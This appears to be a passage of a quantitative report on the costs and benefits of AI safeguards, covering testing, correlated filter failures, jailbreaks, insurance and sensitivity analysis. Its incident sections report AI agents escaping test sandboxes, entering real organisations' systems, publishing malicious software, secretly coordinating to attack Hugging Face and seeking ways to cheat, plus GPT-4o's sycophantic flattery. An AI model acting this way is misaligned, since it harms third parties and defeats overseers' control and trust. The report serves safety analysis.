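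Late results are worth less, and how much less depends on when the developer pays for the safeguards. Suppose the results arrive three months after release and the loss would build up evenly over a year. If the safeguards also cost the same amount each month, the developer can use them for three months and then decide whether to keep them, so the test keeps three-quarters of its value, or $1.61 million. If the whole $5 million is due at the start, the test is worth about $150,000, and the developer has to leave the model unprotected for three months to get that value.

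A developer can waste a good test by ignoring bad results. Suppose it releases the model without safeguards after every clean result but installs them after only half of the flags. Its expected cost is $6.4 million, more than if it had installed safeguards without testing. The test is worth something only if the developer acts on at least 70% of flags.

Several guides try to prevent this by asking developers to settle the decision in advance. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises developers to specify, before building a test, which decisions depend on it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends that reports state which results would trigger which actions, such as a redesign or a decision not to release. A company can still break a written commitment, but outsiders can see when it does.

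*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) links release decisions to two tests, one before safeguards are added and one after. If the model shows dangerous abilities in the first test and still helps with dangerous requests in the second, the company must strengthen its safeguards before release. If the model shows no dangerous abilities in the first test, it may be safe to release even if it is willing to help with such requests. In that case, a developer that trusts the first test can save money on the second.

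### Benefits the simple model leaves out

Red-teaming finds weaknesses that a developer can fix, so it can be worthwhile even if the decision to release never changes. Suppose a red team finds a weakness that would have cut the number of harmful exchanges the filter stops from 900 a month to 450. If attackers would otherwise have used it for two months before the developer noticed, the fix prevents $900,000 of harm, but it prevents almost none if the developer would have found the weakness the next day anyway. Anthropic says that work by British and American government testers "materially improved the security of our systems", but puts no value on the improvement.

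Test results can also persuade people who disagree. Suppose a company thinks there is a 1% chance that its model is dangerous, while a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance. At 1%, the company would release the model without safeguards. If a test flagged the model as dangerous, the company's estimate would rise to 7.5%, enough to justify safeguards. If the regulator made the decision, the test would be worth nothing to it, since it would require safeguards whatever the result. But if the company decides, the regulator should value the test at $14.8 million, because the result could change the company's mind.

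An insurer could use the same evidence to set a premium. After a clean result, the expected loss from an unprotected release falls from $10 million to $2.4 million, so the insurer could charge less. The lower premium should not count as an extra benefit if the calculation already includes the lower expected loss.

Tests may also deter carelessness. A developer that expects an independent team to examine its model has a reason to fix obvious problems first, and attackers may choose a target that nobody has tested. These effects are hard to measure because there are few incidents to count when deterrence works.

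Other testers can also reuse the results. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* argues that laboratories, academics and auditors often pay to repeat the same runs because few of them publish detailed records. Sharing full records would let each group spend its money on new tests. But a detailed record of a successful run that tests a dangerous ability may help an attacker, so testers may have to limit access to it.

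### When the test causes harm

Tests of dangerous abilities can themselves cause damage. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity runs and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

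OpenAI's models escaped by exploiting an unknown flaw. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner had left a connection open. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its report had not noticed the incidents. The earliest incident dates from April, and US Representative Casar's office criticised Anthropic in a letter for taking about three months to find it.

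Six of the 141,006 runs were involved, or about one in 23,500. If each such run caused $1 million of damage on average, an evaluation with 1,000 runs would have an expected accident cost of about $43,000, more than the cost of computing power for the benchmarks in the budget above. This estimate is rough because the damage figure is invented, four of the six runs came from the same evaluation, and the rate depends on how testers set up the environment.

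The UK AI Security Institute reported a much higher rate in tests where it deliberately gave models internet access. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic frena las evaluaciones externas de IA tras incidentes de ciberseguridad*, there were 19 actions outside the permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs. The institute found no evidence that these actions caused damage. Internet access makes a test more realistic, so a developer may have to accept a higher risk of accidents to get a more accurate result.

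Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations on July 23. By August 31, it had resumed both its internal tests and those by outside partners, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* says that the pause in external tests lasted several weeks. During such a pause, a developer has to delay decisions or make them without the test. Making the $5 million decision without the test costs an extra $2.15 million.

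Some of the costs are permanent, because new precautions make every later test more expensive. When partners test its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards, Anthropic now asks them to check before every evaluation that the environment is isolated, tell the model what is out of bounds, and monitor each run in real time. It has also built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape and alerts a person. These precautions should also make accidents less likely.

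Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but that effort began in April, months before the company discovered the incidents. Including their salaries would therefore overstate the cost of the incidents.

### Counting research years instead of dollars

Funders also have to compare tests with programmes whose benefits are harder to price, such as training researchers. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, commissioned models that measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years. These count the extra research that a programme leads to, weighted by who does it, how able they are and how relevant the topic is to AI safety. Some of the results are:

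| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest to detect hidden behaviour planted in AI models | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Safety workshop at a major conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at the same conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Funding one talented scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

The social event looks by far the best, but a funder couldn't spend $1 million on it and expect 29,000 research years. Socials don't scale well, and the figure depends on a cheap event slightly changing what many people work on for years afterwards.

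The weights are largely the modellers' own judgements. An hour of a professor's time counts as much as ten hours of a scientist's, and research on hidden behaviour counts ten times as much as research on making models robust to attack. A hypothetical contest on a topic with a weight of 100 would gain 490 research years for $50,000, mostly because of the higher weight.

In the models, research also loses 20% of its value with each year of delay, so one research year today is worth about six research years eight years from now. If research instead became 20% more valuable each year, because better AI systems will be available to study, one research year today would be worth only 0.23 of a research year eight years from now. The value of research done eight years from now therefore differs by a factor of about 26 between the two assumptions, which can determine whether a funder supports students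 or established researchers.

The Center for AI Safety describes the analysis as a starting point for discussion. If funders accept the analysis's weights, its models can help them compare two research programmes. To compare either programme with a content filter, they would also need to know how much harm a research year prevents.

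## When one failure reaches many users

The filter in the worked example lets through an average of 100 harmful exchanges a month. That could mean about 100 every month, or none for most of the year and then 1,000 at once. Users of one assistant share its model weights, filter and updates, so a single fault can make a safeguard fail for many of them at the same time (a common-cause failure). Attackers also share what they find, and a jailbreak that works in one account usually works in all of them.

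### The same average, a much worse month

If each of the 1,000 harmful exchanges in a month independently has a 10% chance of slipping past the filter, about 100 get through, and the number stays between 81 and 119 in about 95% of months. If instead all 1,000 get through in an average of one month in ten and none do in the other months, the average is still 100 a month.

At $1,000 each, the expected damage is $100,000 a month in both cases, so the formula for net benefit gives the same answer. A developer who cares only about the average can ignore the difference.

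The difference matters when damage grows faster than the number of harmful answers. A bank's fraud team may be able to freeze 100 stolen payments in a month but not 1,000, and a hospital can treat a few poisonings more easily than a few hundred. Suppose n harmful answers in a month cause $10 × n² of damage, so that 100 still cause $100,000. If the exchanges fail independently, the average of n² is 10,090 and expected damage is about $101,000 a month. If they all fail together, the average is 100,000 and expected damage is $1 million.

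Without a filter, all 1,000 exchanges would get through every month and cause $10 million of damage. The filter prevents $9.9 million of that if failures are independent and $9 million if they aren't, so it is easily worth its $150,000 cost either way. But a measure that made failures independent, without stopping any more exchanges on average, would be worth about $900,000 a month.

Damage can also grow more slowly than the number of harmful answers. If ten criminals get instructions for exploiting the same software flaw, the tenth may find that the others have already robbed the victims or the owners have fixed the flaw. If damage grew with the square root of the number, at $10,000 × √n, simultaneous failures would cause about $32,000 a month on average, about a third of the damage from independent failures. A developer should therefore estimate how damage grows for each kind of harm before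 paying extra to avoid common failures.

### Measuring how far failures go together

Most real cases lie between complete independence and complete dependence. The variance of the number of failures is:

Variance = N·p·(1−p)·[1 + (N−1)·ρ]

Here N is the number of harmful exchanges, p is the chance that any one of them slips through, and ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two. If ρ is 0, one failure says nothing about the next. If ρ is 1, they all fail or none do. In between, once one exchange has slipped through, the chance that another does is p + ρ(1−p). For the 1,000 harmful exchanges in the example:

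| ρ | Chance that an exchange slips through if another has | Standard deviation of the monthly number | Expected damage at $10 × n² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 9 | $101,000 |
| 0.01 | 10.9% | 31 | $110,000 |
| 0.1 | 19% | 95 | $191,000 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 212 | $550,000 |
| 1 | 100% | 300 | $1,000,000 |

A correlation of 0.01 would be almost impossible to notice in pairs of exchanges, yet it more than triples the standard deviation. More traffic doesn't average out this extra variation. With a million harmful exchanges, the share that slips through would vary from month to month by about 0.03 percentage points if there were no correlation, and by three points if the correlation were 0.01.

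Even ρ doesn't fully describe how bad a month can get. Suppose one filter's miss rate varies from month to month but usually stays below 20% (it follows a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 9). Another filter normally misses 9.1% of harmful exchanges but has a 1% chance each month of failing completely. Both average 100 failures a month, with a correlation of 0.09. The first filter would let through more than 900 harmful exchanges about once in a billion months, while the second would do so about once in eight years.

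A developer should therefore report the tail of the distribution beside the mean. One way is to give the average number of failures in the worst 1% of months:

| How the filter fails | Mean | Standard deviation | Average in the worst 1% of months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 100 | 9 | 125 |
| Miss rate drifts | 100 | 91 | 460 |
| 1% chance of complete failure | 100 | 91 | 1,000 |
| 10% chance of complete failure | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |

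Past logs are a poor source for the last column because rare failures may not appear in them. A filter with a 1% monthly chance of complete failure has a 79% chance of running for two years without one. The developer has to identify what could disable the filter for everyone, such as a bad update, a crashed server or a published jailbreak, and estimate how often each would happen and how long the failure would last.

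### Tests that repeat each other

Correlation also reduces what a developer learns from a test. Suppose a test has 10,000 prompts built from 100 templates, with 100 prompts per template that differ only in details such as the name of a chemical. A model that refuses one of them will probably refuse most of the others from the same template. The number of independent prompts that would give the same precision is the effective sample size:

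Effective sample size = n / [1 + (m−1)·ρ]

Here n is the number of prompts, m is the number per template, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. If ρ is 0.2, the 10,000 prompts carry as much information as about 480 independent ones. If the model passes them all, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 0.6%, compared with 0.03% if all 10,000 prompts were independent.

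Writing more prompts from the same templates would hardly help, because the effective sample size couldn't exceed 500 even with a million prompts per template. With 1,000 templates and ten prompts from each, the test would still have 10,000 prompts, but its effective sample size would be about 3,600. Paying an expert to write new templates is therefore usually better than having a model generate thousands of variations.

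A developer can estimate ρ by measuring how much the failure rate varies between templates. This doesn't work when the model passes every prompt, which is also when a large test looks most reassuring. The developer then has to use a value from an earlier model or a similar test.

### Filters with the same blind spots

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, illustrate the usual argument for combining safeguards with slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but a harmful request gets through only if it finds a hole in all of them. How much protection this gives depends on whether the holes line up. If two filters each miss a share p of harmful exchanges, the share that both miss is:

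Joint miss rate = p² + ρ·p·(1−p)

Two filters that each miss 10% together miss 1% if their misses are independent and 5.5% if the misses have a correlation of 0.5. In the worked example, adding the second filter would prevent $90,000 of harm a month in the first case, $45,000 in the second, and none if the misses were perfectly correlated.

A weaker filter can therefore be the better second layer. A filter that missed 55% of harmful exchanges would also bring the joint miss rate down to 5.5% if its misses were independent of the first filter's. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) similarly argues that researchers across AI safety should often favour techniques that fail in different ways over ones that fail less often.

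Measured combinations of filters fall between independence and complete overlap. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 15 defences, separately and together, against jailbreaks on two older models. Some of the defences were input guards, which screen prompts, and others were output guards, which screen the prompt and answer together. This table compares the share of the original attack success that remained with the share that independent defences would have left:

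| Combination | Remaining if independent | Remaining in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Two output guards | 9.6% | 16.3% |
| Three output guards | 3.2% | 13.3% |
| A pair of input guards and a pair of output guards | 2.9% | 5.4% |

The two output guards reduced attack success by 67.0% and 70.8% separately and by 83.7% together, which implies a correlation of about 0.3 between their misses. If each pair of guards is treated as a single filter, the correlation between the input pair's misses and the output pair's is a little under 0.2. This suggests that misses overlap less between filters at different stages, though the evidence is rough. The figures are averages over five kinds of attack, and the attackers had several tries at each goal.

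Overlap also has an advantage, because filters that miss the same requests may also wrongly block the same harmless requests. The two output guards lowered a measure of answer quality by 4.1% and 6.8% separately, but by only 7.4% together. If their mistakes had never overlapped, the loss would have been almost 11%.

Four guards still cost more than two. Two input guards and two output guards together added about half a second to a small model's response time. If users' time is worth $20 an hour, a delay of that length would cost about $2.7 million a month in the worked example, more than the entire harm from misuse.

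The overlap would probably be larger in a real attack, because a determined attacker would search for requests that get past every layer. Luo and Han instead chose their attacks by testing models without these defences.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Models from different companies can share blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of language models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which is a problem for a developer who wants to combine the two best models on the market.

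Agreement on a wrong answer doesn't measure how often both models are wrong, so it isn't the same as ρ. Kohli (2026) measured the correlation directly in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. By the formula for effective sample size, the nine models are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones.

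All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on less than one. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same quality. A developer who has several models review flagged exchanges shouldn't treat a unanimous verdict as nearly certain.

Adding more judges hardly helps, because at this level of correlation even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6 independent ones. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that a panel of 32 provided only about two effective votes on similar tasks. Choosing the panel more carefully worked better. Starting with the most accurate five or seven judges, they replaced at most two with models ranked 15th or lower. This raised a measure of the panel's diversity by 25% to 56% and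 made its majority vote slightly more accurate.

The correlation can be even higher on other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three leading models on 568 forecasting questions, while errors among human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. At a correlation of 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

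None of these tasks involves detecting harmful requests, so a developer can't simply enter 0.39 or 0.77 into the formula for two filters. Filters from one supplier can also make different mistakes if their designs differ, as Anthropic's probe and classifier do. Safeguards that don't read the text, such as identity checks or screening of DNA orders, probably have even less in common with a filter.

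### A jailbreak that everyone can use

Once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, many misusers can get past a filter in the same way, whereas its failures were previously scattered. In the worked example, the filter prevents $30,000 of harm a day. If every misuser learned of a jailbreak and the developer took 30 days to fix it, the loss would be $900,000. A fix within one day would reduce the loss to $30,000. With two such jailbreaks a year, the faster response would be worth $1.74 million a year, or $145,000 a month, nearly as much as the filter costs.

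Developers have more time to respond when a harm takes a long time to prepare. Clymer and colleagues simulated an assistant that novices use for projects lasting weeks or months. In the simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. The yearly rate of successful attacks rises quickly and then levels off, but it takes three months to cross the developer's risk threshold. The hypothetical developer promises to respond within one month, so it would fix the safeguards or restrict access in time.

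The three-month figure comes from invented inputs and three assumptions: once the safeguards fail, the assistant is as helpful as an unprotected one; someone partway through a project keeps their progress and continues at the unprotected speed; and the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try or when they start.

The assumption about the number of attempts is the weakest. News of a working jailbreak could attract people who would never have looked for one. If the number of misusers in the worked example tripled, misuse would cause $3 million of damage in a month without a working filter, compared with $100,000 in a normal month.

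Clymer and colleagues also say that one month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. The developer in their example therefore adds known jailbreaks to its training data and updates the model and its classifiers every 24 hours. It also pays people who report jailbreaks, and it buys jailbreaks on black markets when a novice could afford them.

If no fix works, the developer can switch the assistant off. In the worked example, this would mean refusing about 33 million harmless requests a day, at a cost of $3.3 million. That is worthwhile only if each harmful exchange does at least $100,000 of damage. Refusing all requests about one dangerous topic costs much less, about $3,300 a day if the topic accounts for one exchange in 1,000.

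### An update that reached everyone

A failure can reach many users without an attacker. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

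OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The company began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Tests before the launch had mostly looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. A trial with ten times as many users would probably have given the same result, because it would still have measured whether users liked the update. OpenAI's early assessment is that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may together have caused the problem.

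It took most of the five days to notice the problem, so faster detection would have saved more time than a faster rollback. A developer can also limit how many people a bad update reaches. In the worked example, an update that is live for five days affects about 167 million exchanges. If the developer releases it to only 1% of users for those five days, it affects fewer than 2 million. However, everyone else then has to wait for the update's improvements.

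A small trial group helps only if the developer checks for the right problems. OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its tests and said it would block launches over qualitative warnings even when the metrics look good. It also planned an optional early phase for users to try a model and give direct feedback.

### Agents that joined forces

In the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, the failures spread from one AI agent to another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity test. They were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

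The agents' failures shared several causes. Most of the activity came from copies of one internal model. Many of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and flaws in the shared test environment let them find each other. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimates in a summary with the same title that a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. We would need to know how many copies of GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the test to tell whether it was less likely to join in.

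The evidence that the agents influenced each other comes from their messages and transcripts. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that could be traced to a single coordinating agent. The number of agents that attacked, 700, isn't enough evidence by itself. If OpenAI had launched 30,000 agents and each had independently had a 2.3% chance of attacking, about 700 would have done so.

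METR also found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Damage can therefore grow faster than the number of agents, and a test that runs each agent in real isolation would miss this. The estimate based on Anthropic's incidents misses it too, because it multiplies an accident rate per run by the number of runs.

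Early detection could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. More than 50 agents had joined the message board within a few hours of the first message on July 8, but the attack did not begin until July 11, which left three days for an alert. Monitoring each agent separately might not have triggered one, so a developer that runs thousands of agents should also monitor for contact between them.

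METR's account is incomplete. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, saw only part of the data and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Their figures cover July 7 to 13 and leave out related activity before and after.

### Why insurers limit cover

Insurance works well when few customers suffer a loss at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies that use the assistant, and each has a 1% chance a year of making a $1 million claim. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. How much money it must keep in reserve depends on whether the claims have a common cause:

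| | Independent claims | One fault causes all claims |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Capital needed for a very bad year | $20 million | $1 billion |
| Yearly cost of that capital at 5% | $1 million | $50 million |
| Premium per company, before other costs | $11,000 | $60,000 |

If claims are independent, $20 million is enough in more than 99% of years. A common fault would instead produce 1,000 claims in 1% of years and none in the rest. Few companies would pay $60,000 to cover an expected loss of $10,000, but an insurer that charged $11,000 would go bankrupt the first time the fault occurred.

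The insurer can limit its losses by capping what it pays for any one event or by excluding losses caused by faults in a shared AI model. With a cap of $50 million, each of the 1,000 companies would get $50,000 towards its $1 million loss. The insurer could also look for customers who use different models, but if those models make similar mistakes, having 500 customers on each of two models spreads the risk less than it seems to.

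A developer may worry less than its insurer does about failures that reach many users at once. Suppose the developer is liable for all the harm in the worked example but has only $500,000 to pay with. If 100 exchanges slip through every month, it pays the full $100,000 each month. If instead all 1,000 slip through in one month out of ten, it goes bankrupt after paying half of the $1 million, and the victims bear the rest. Its expected monthly cost is therefore $50,000 rather than $100,000, although the expected harm is the same. This gives a regulator a reason to ask about the worst months separately.

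### One fix for everyone

When users share one system, a repair also reaches all of them at once. OpenAI could change GPT-4o's instructions for all its users in one night. If 1,000 companies had been running their own copies of an open-weight model, each would have had to learn about the problem and install a fix. In the worked example, a jailbreak that the developer fixes within a day costs $30,000. If the same traffic were spread over companies that took 30 days on average to fix the jailbreak, it would cost $900,000.

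Dividing users among different systems helps against accidents but can make deliberate misuse worse. Suppose ten services each handle a tenth of the traffic, and each service's filter has an independent 10% chance of failing completely in a given month. If users stay where they are, an average of 100 harmful exchanges still get through each month, but it becomes extremely unlikely that all 1,000 do in the same month. If damage grows with the square of the number that get through, expected damage falls from $1 million to $190,000.

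But misusers can look for a filter that has failed. At least one of the ten is down in 65% of months, and if every misuser finds it, an average of about 650 harmful exchanges get through instead of 100. Using different filters protects best when a request has to pass all of them, and worst when an attacker needs to find only one that has failed.

A shared fix can also fail for many users at once. Suppose the developer in the worked example responds to a jailbreak by hurriedly lowering the filter's threshold, and false refusals rise from 0.05% to 1% of harmless exchanges. This costs about $32,000 a day, slightly more than the $30,000 of harm that the jailbreak would have caused.

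## Which inputs decide the answer

The cheap filter in the worked example pays for itself if more than about 1.7 exchanges in 10 million are harmful, so the estimate of one in a million can be up to six times too high without changing the decision. If only one exchange in 10 million is harmful, the filter loses $60,000 a month, because it costs $150,000 and avoids $90,000 of harm. On the same traffic, Anthropic's first design pays for itself only if more than about 3 exchanges in a million are harmful.

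### Break-even values

With no fixed costs, the break-even base rate is:

Break-even base rate = (c + f·w) / (r·h + f·w)

The number of exchanges doesn't appear because costs and benefits both grow in proportion to it. The same method gives a break-even value for every other input. In this table, the plausible ranges are illustrative, and each row changes one input while the others keep their values from the example:

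| Input | Example | Break-even | Plausible range | Net benefit per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 6 million | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 | −$60,000 to $8.85 million |
| Damage per harmful exchange | $1,000 | $167 | $100 to $10,000 | −$60,000 to $8.85 million |
| Recall | 90% | 15% | 35% to 99% | $200,000 to $840,000 |
| Compute per exchange | $0.0001 | $0.00085 | $0.00005 to $0.0005 | $800,000 to $350,000 |
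| False positive rate | 0.05% | 0.8% | 0.03% to 0.38% | $770,000 to $420,000 |
| Cost of a false refusal | $0.10 | $1.60 | $0.03 to $1.60 | $785,000 to $0 |

An input can change the decision by itself only if its plausible range extends past its break-even value. The ranges for the base rate and the damage do, and the range for the cost of a false refusal just reaches its break-even value. Measuring the compute more exactly would be a waste of effort. Recall could also change the decision if misusers had a universal jailbreak, because it could then fall well below 15%.

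In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anterola, Ball and colleagues test a published estimate in this way. They start from worldwide cybercrime damage of $500 billion a year and estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion. They compare this with the $1 billion figure in California's AI safety law. To keep the added damage below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut misusers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have with public access.

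The starting figure of $500 billion could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The added damage from public access changes in proportion, from $13.6 billion to $136 billion, so it exceeds $1 billion across the whole range. It would still exceed $1 billion if defensive AI cancelled all the added damage from common attacks such as phishing, leaving $18.25 billion with the central starting figure or $3.65 billion with the lowest. The result for access restricted to vetted users is less certain, because the added damage is below $1 billion at the central value but close to it at the top of the range.

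These tests cover only some of the inputs. Anterola and colleagues chose the effects of AI and of access restrictions themselves, and they leave a full simulation of the uncertainty to later work. They also note that the law's $1 billion refers to a single incident, while their figure is the total of a year of mostly small losses.

### Why better recall adds so little

The harm avoided is the product N·π·r·h, so a 1% change in the base rate (π), recall (r) or damage (h) changes it by 1%. A developer may easily misjudge the base rate or the damage tenfold, which changes the estimate tenfold. Raising recall from 90% to 99% increases the harm avoided by only 10%, from $900,000 to $990,000.

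Net benefit changes by a larger percentage than the benefit does because the costs stay the same. In the example, a 1% change in the base rate changes net benefit by 1.2%. If the base rate were 2 in 10 million, net benefit would be only $30,000, and a 10% error in the base rate would change it by 60%.

However, the same improvement in recall cuts the remaining harm by 90%, from 100 harmful exchanges a month to ten. This matters more if the developer has to keep risk below a fixed ceiling. Suppose a regulator allows at most a one-in-5,000 chance a year of the $1 billion loss:

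| Recall | Yearly chance of the loss | Below the ceiling? |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1 in 83 | No |
| 90% | 1 in 830 | No |
| 95% | 1 in 1,700 | No |
| 99% | 1 in 8,300 | Yes |

The filter needs a recall of at least 98.3%. Near that level, a fall from 99% to 98% doubles the remaining harm, so a developer that has to keep harm under a ceiling must measure recall much more precisely than one that only wants to know whether the filter pays for itself.

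The two approaches can also give different answers about whether to have a filter at all. With a base rate of one in 10 million, the unprotected assistant has a one-in-830 chance a year of causing the loss, which is above the ceiling, so a filter is required. The cheap filter would cut the risk to one in 8,300 but cost $60,000 a month more than it saves.

### Changing several inputs together

Varying one input at a time can make an estimate look safer than it is. The base rate, recall or damage alone would have to fall below a sixth of the developer's estimate for the filter to lose money. But if all three are half as high as estimated, the benefit falls to an eighth, or $112,500, and the filter loses $37,500 a month.

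A two-way table shows which combinations are dangerous. Here is the monthly net benefit for different base rates and levels of recall:

| Base rate | 35% recall | 50% recall | 90% recall | 99% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | −$115,000 | −$100,000 | −$60,000 | −$51,000 |
| 3 in 10 million | −$45,000 | $0 | $120,000 | $147,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | $200,000 | $350,000 | $750,000 | $840,000 |
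| 1 in 100,000 | $3.35 million | $4.85 million | $8.85 million | $9.75 million |

Recall determines whether the filter is worth its cost only in a narrow band between one in 10 million and one in 100,000. At one in 10 million, no improvement in recall can make the filter worth its cost, while at one in 100,000 even a poor filter is well worth it.

Righetti found a similar effect in his model of bioterrorism, which starts from about 2,000 expected deaths a year. If the share of science graduates who could make a virus rises to 10%, the total is less than 10,000. If instead the share who would try rises to one in a million, the total is less than 33,000. Adding the two increases would give at most 41,000 deaths, but changing both inputs together gives more than 100,000. He warns that ignoring such interactions could lead to a large underestimate.

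Tables become unmanageable with more than two or three inputs. Commey instead varied 13 inputs together and compared results between the lowest and highest quarter of each input's range. Keeping a model's weights private was the best policy in 2.5% of cases when casual misuse was low and in 38.2% when it was high. The speed at which skilled attackers find a substitute made less difference, with the share falling from 25.3% when that speed was low to 12.9% when it was high. His paper is mainly about that speed, yet casual misuse and the benefits of open release both affected the choice of policy more. He also marks combinations where the two best policies are almost equal, which stops readers from taking a tiny lead seriously.

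### Drawing every input at random

A Monte Carlo simulation assigns each uncertain input a probability distribution, draws one value from each, calculates the net benefit, and repeats this thousands of times. The results show the filter's average net benefit and how likely it is to lose money.

For inputs that could be several times too high or too low, analysts often use a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the input follows a bell curve. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that an input lies within a factor of ten of its median. The standard deviation of the logarithm is then:

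s = ln(10) / 1.645 = 1.40

The mean is higher than the median by a factor of:

Mean / median = e^(s²/2) = 2.7

The mean is higher than the median because an upward error adds more than an equally likely downward error subtracts. For example, the mean of 0.1, 1 and 10 is 3.7, although the median is 1.

The s² of a product of independent inputs is the sum of their s² values. For three inputs, each with s = 1.40, the product's mean is e^(3 × 1.40² / 2), or about 19, times its median, and its 90% interval runs from 1/54 of the median to 54 times the median.

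Using the mean benefit instead of the median can reverse a decision. Suppose the developer's median base rate is one in 10 million, and it is equally unsure about the base rate, the uplift and the damage from one success. The filter costs $150,000 a month and its median benefit is $90,000, so a developer who uses medians would expect to lose $60,000 a month and reject it. The mean benefit is $1.7 million, so the same developer would install it if it used means, expecting to gain about $1.55 million a month. The filter pays for itself in only 42% of draws, but it never loses more than its cost and occasionally saves many millions.

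A cost-benefit comparison still has to use the mean, since fire insurance would look like a bad purchase based on the median year alone. But the mean depends heavily on values that nobody has observed. In this simulation, the highest 1% of draws account for 54% of the mean. If the benefit could never exceed 100 times its median, the mean would fall from 19 to 8.5 times the median, and the expected gain from $1.55 million to about $620,000.

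Righetti's evidence on epidemics has the same problem. Most of his sources imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the range to 0.4 million to 1.1 million.

Wider input ranges also raise the mean. If the developer knew each of the three inputs only to within a factor of 20 instead of 10, the mean would be 145 times the median. Someone could therefore justify a safeguard by claiming to know less about the inputs. A developer should explain the width of each range and report both the median and the mean.

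The number of draws also matters when a few extreme values dominate the mean. In the three-input case, the simulated mean has a standard error of about 60% with 1,000 draws. The error would be about 6% with 100,000 draws, the number Righetti used.

A simulation can also show what to measure next. When the inputs are independent and log-normal, each input's share of the uncertainty is its s² divided by the total s². If the developer knows the damage within a factor of 30, the base rate within a factor of ten and recall within a factor of 1.2, the damage accounts for 68% of the uncertainty, the base rate for 31% and recall for 0.2%. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes a similar breakdown for attacks that use AI.

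### Inputs that move together

The factor of 19 assumes that the three inputs are independent. The mean is about 360 times the median if the logarithms of each pair of inputs have a correlation of 0.5, but only 4.3 times the median if the correlation is −0.25. The assumed correlation can therefore matter more than any single input.

Some inputs depend on each other because of how people behave. Recall and the base rate are linked because a filter deters some misusers. In Righetti's model, people who succeed in the laboratory are probably unusually capable, which also makes them more likely to carry out an attack. To keep the model simple, he raises the probability that they carry out an attack by judgement instead of adding a correlation.

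A stricter filter threshold raises both recall and false refusals. A simulation that draws the two rates independently will therefore include filters that nobody can build, with 99% recall and hardly any false refusals. The developer should instead draw one threshold and take both rates at that threshold from the same test.

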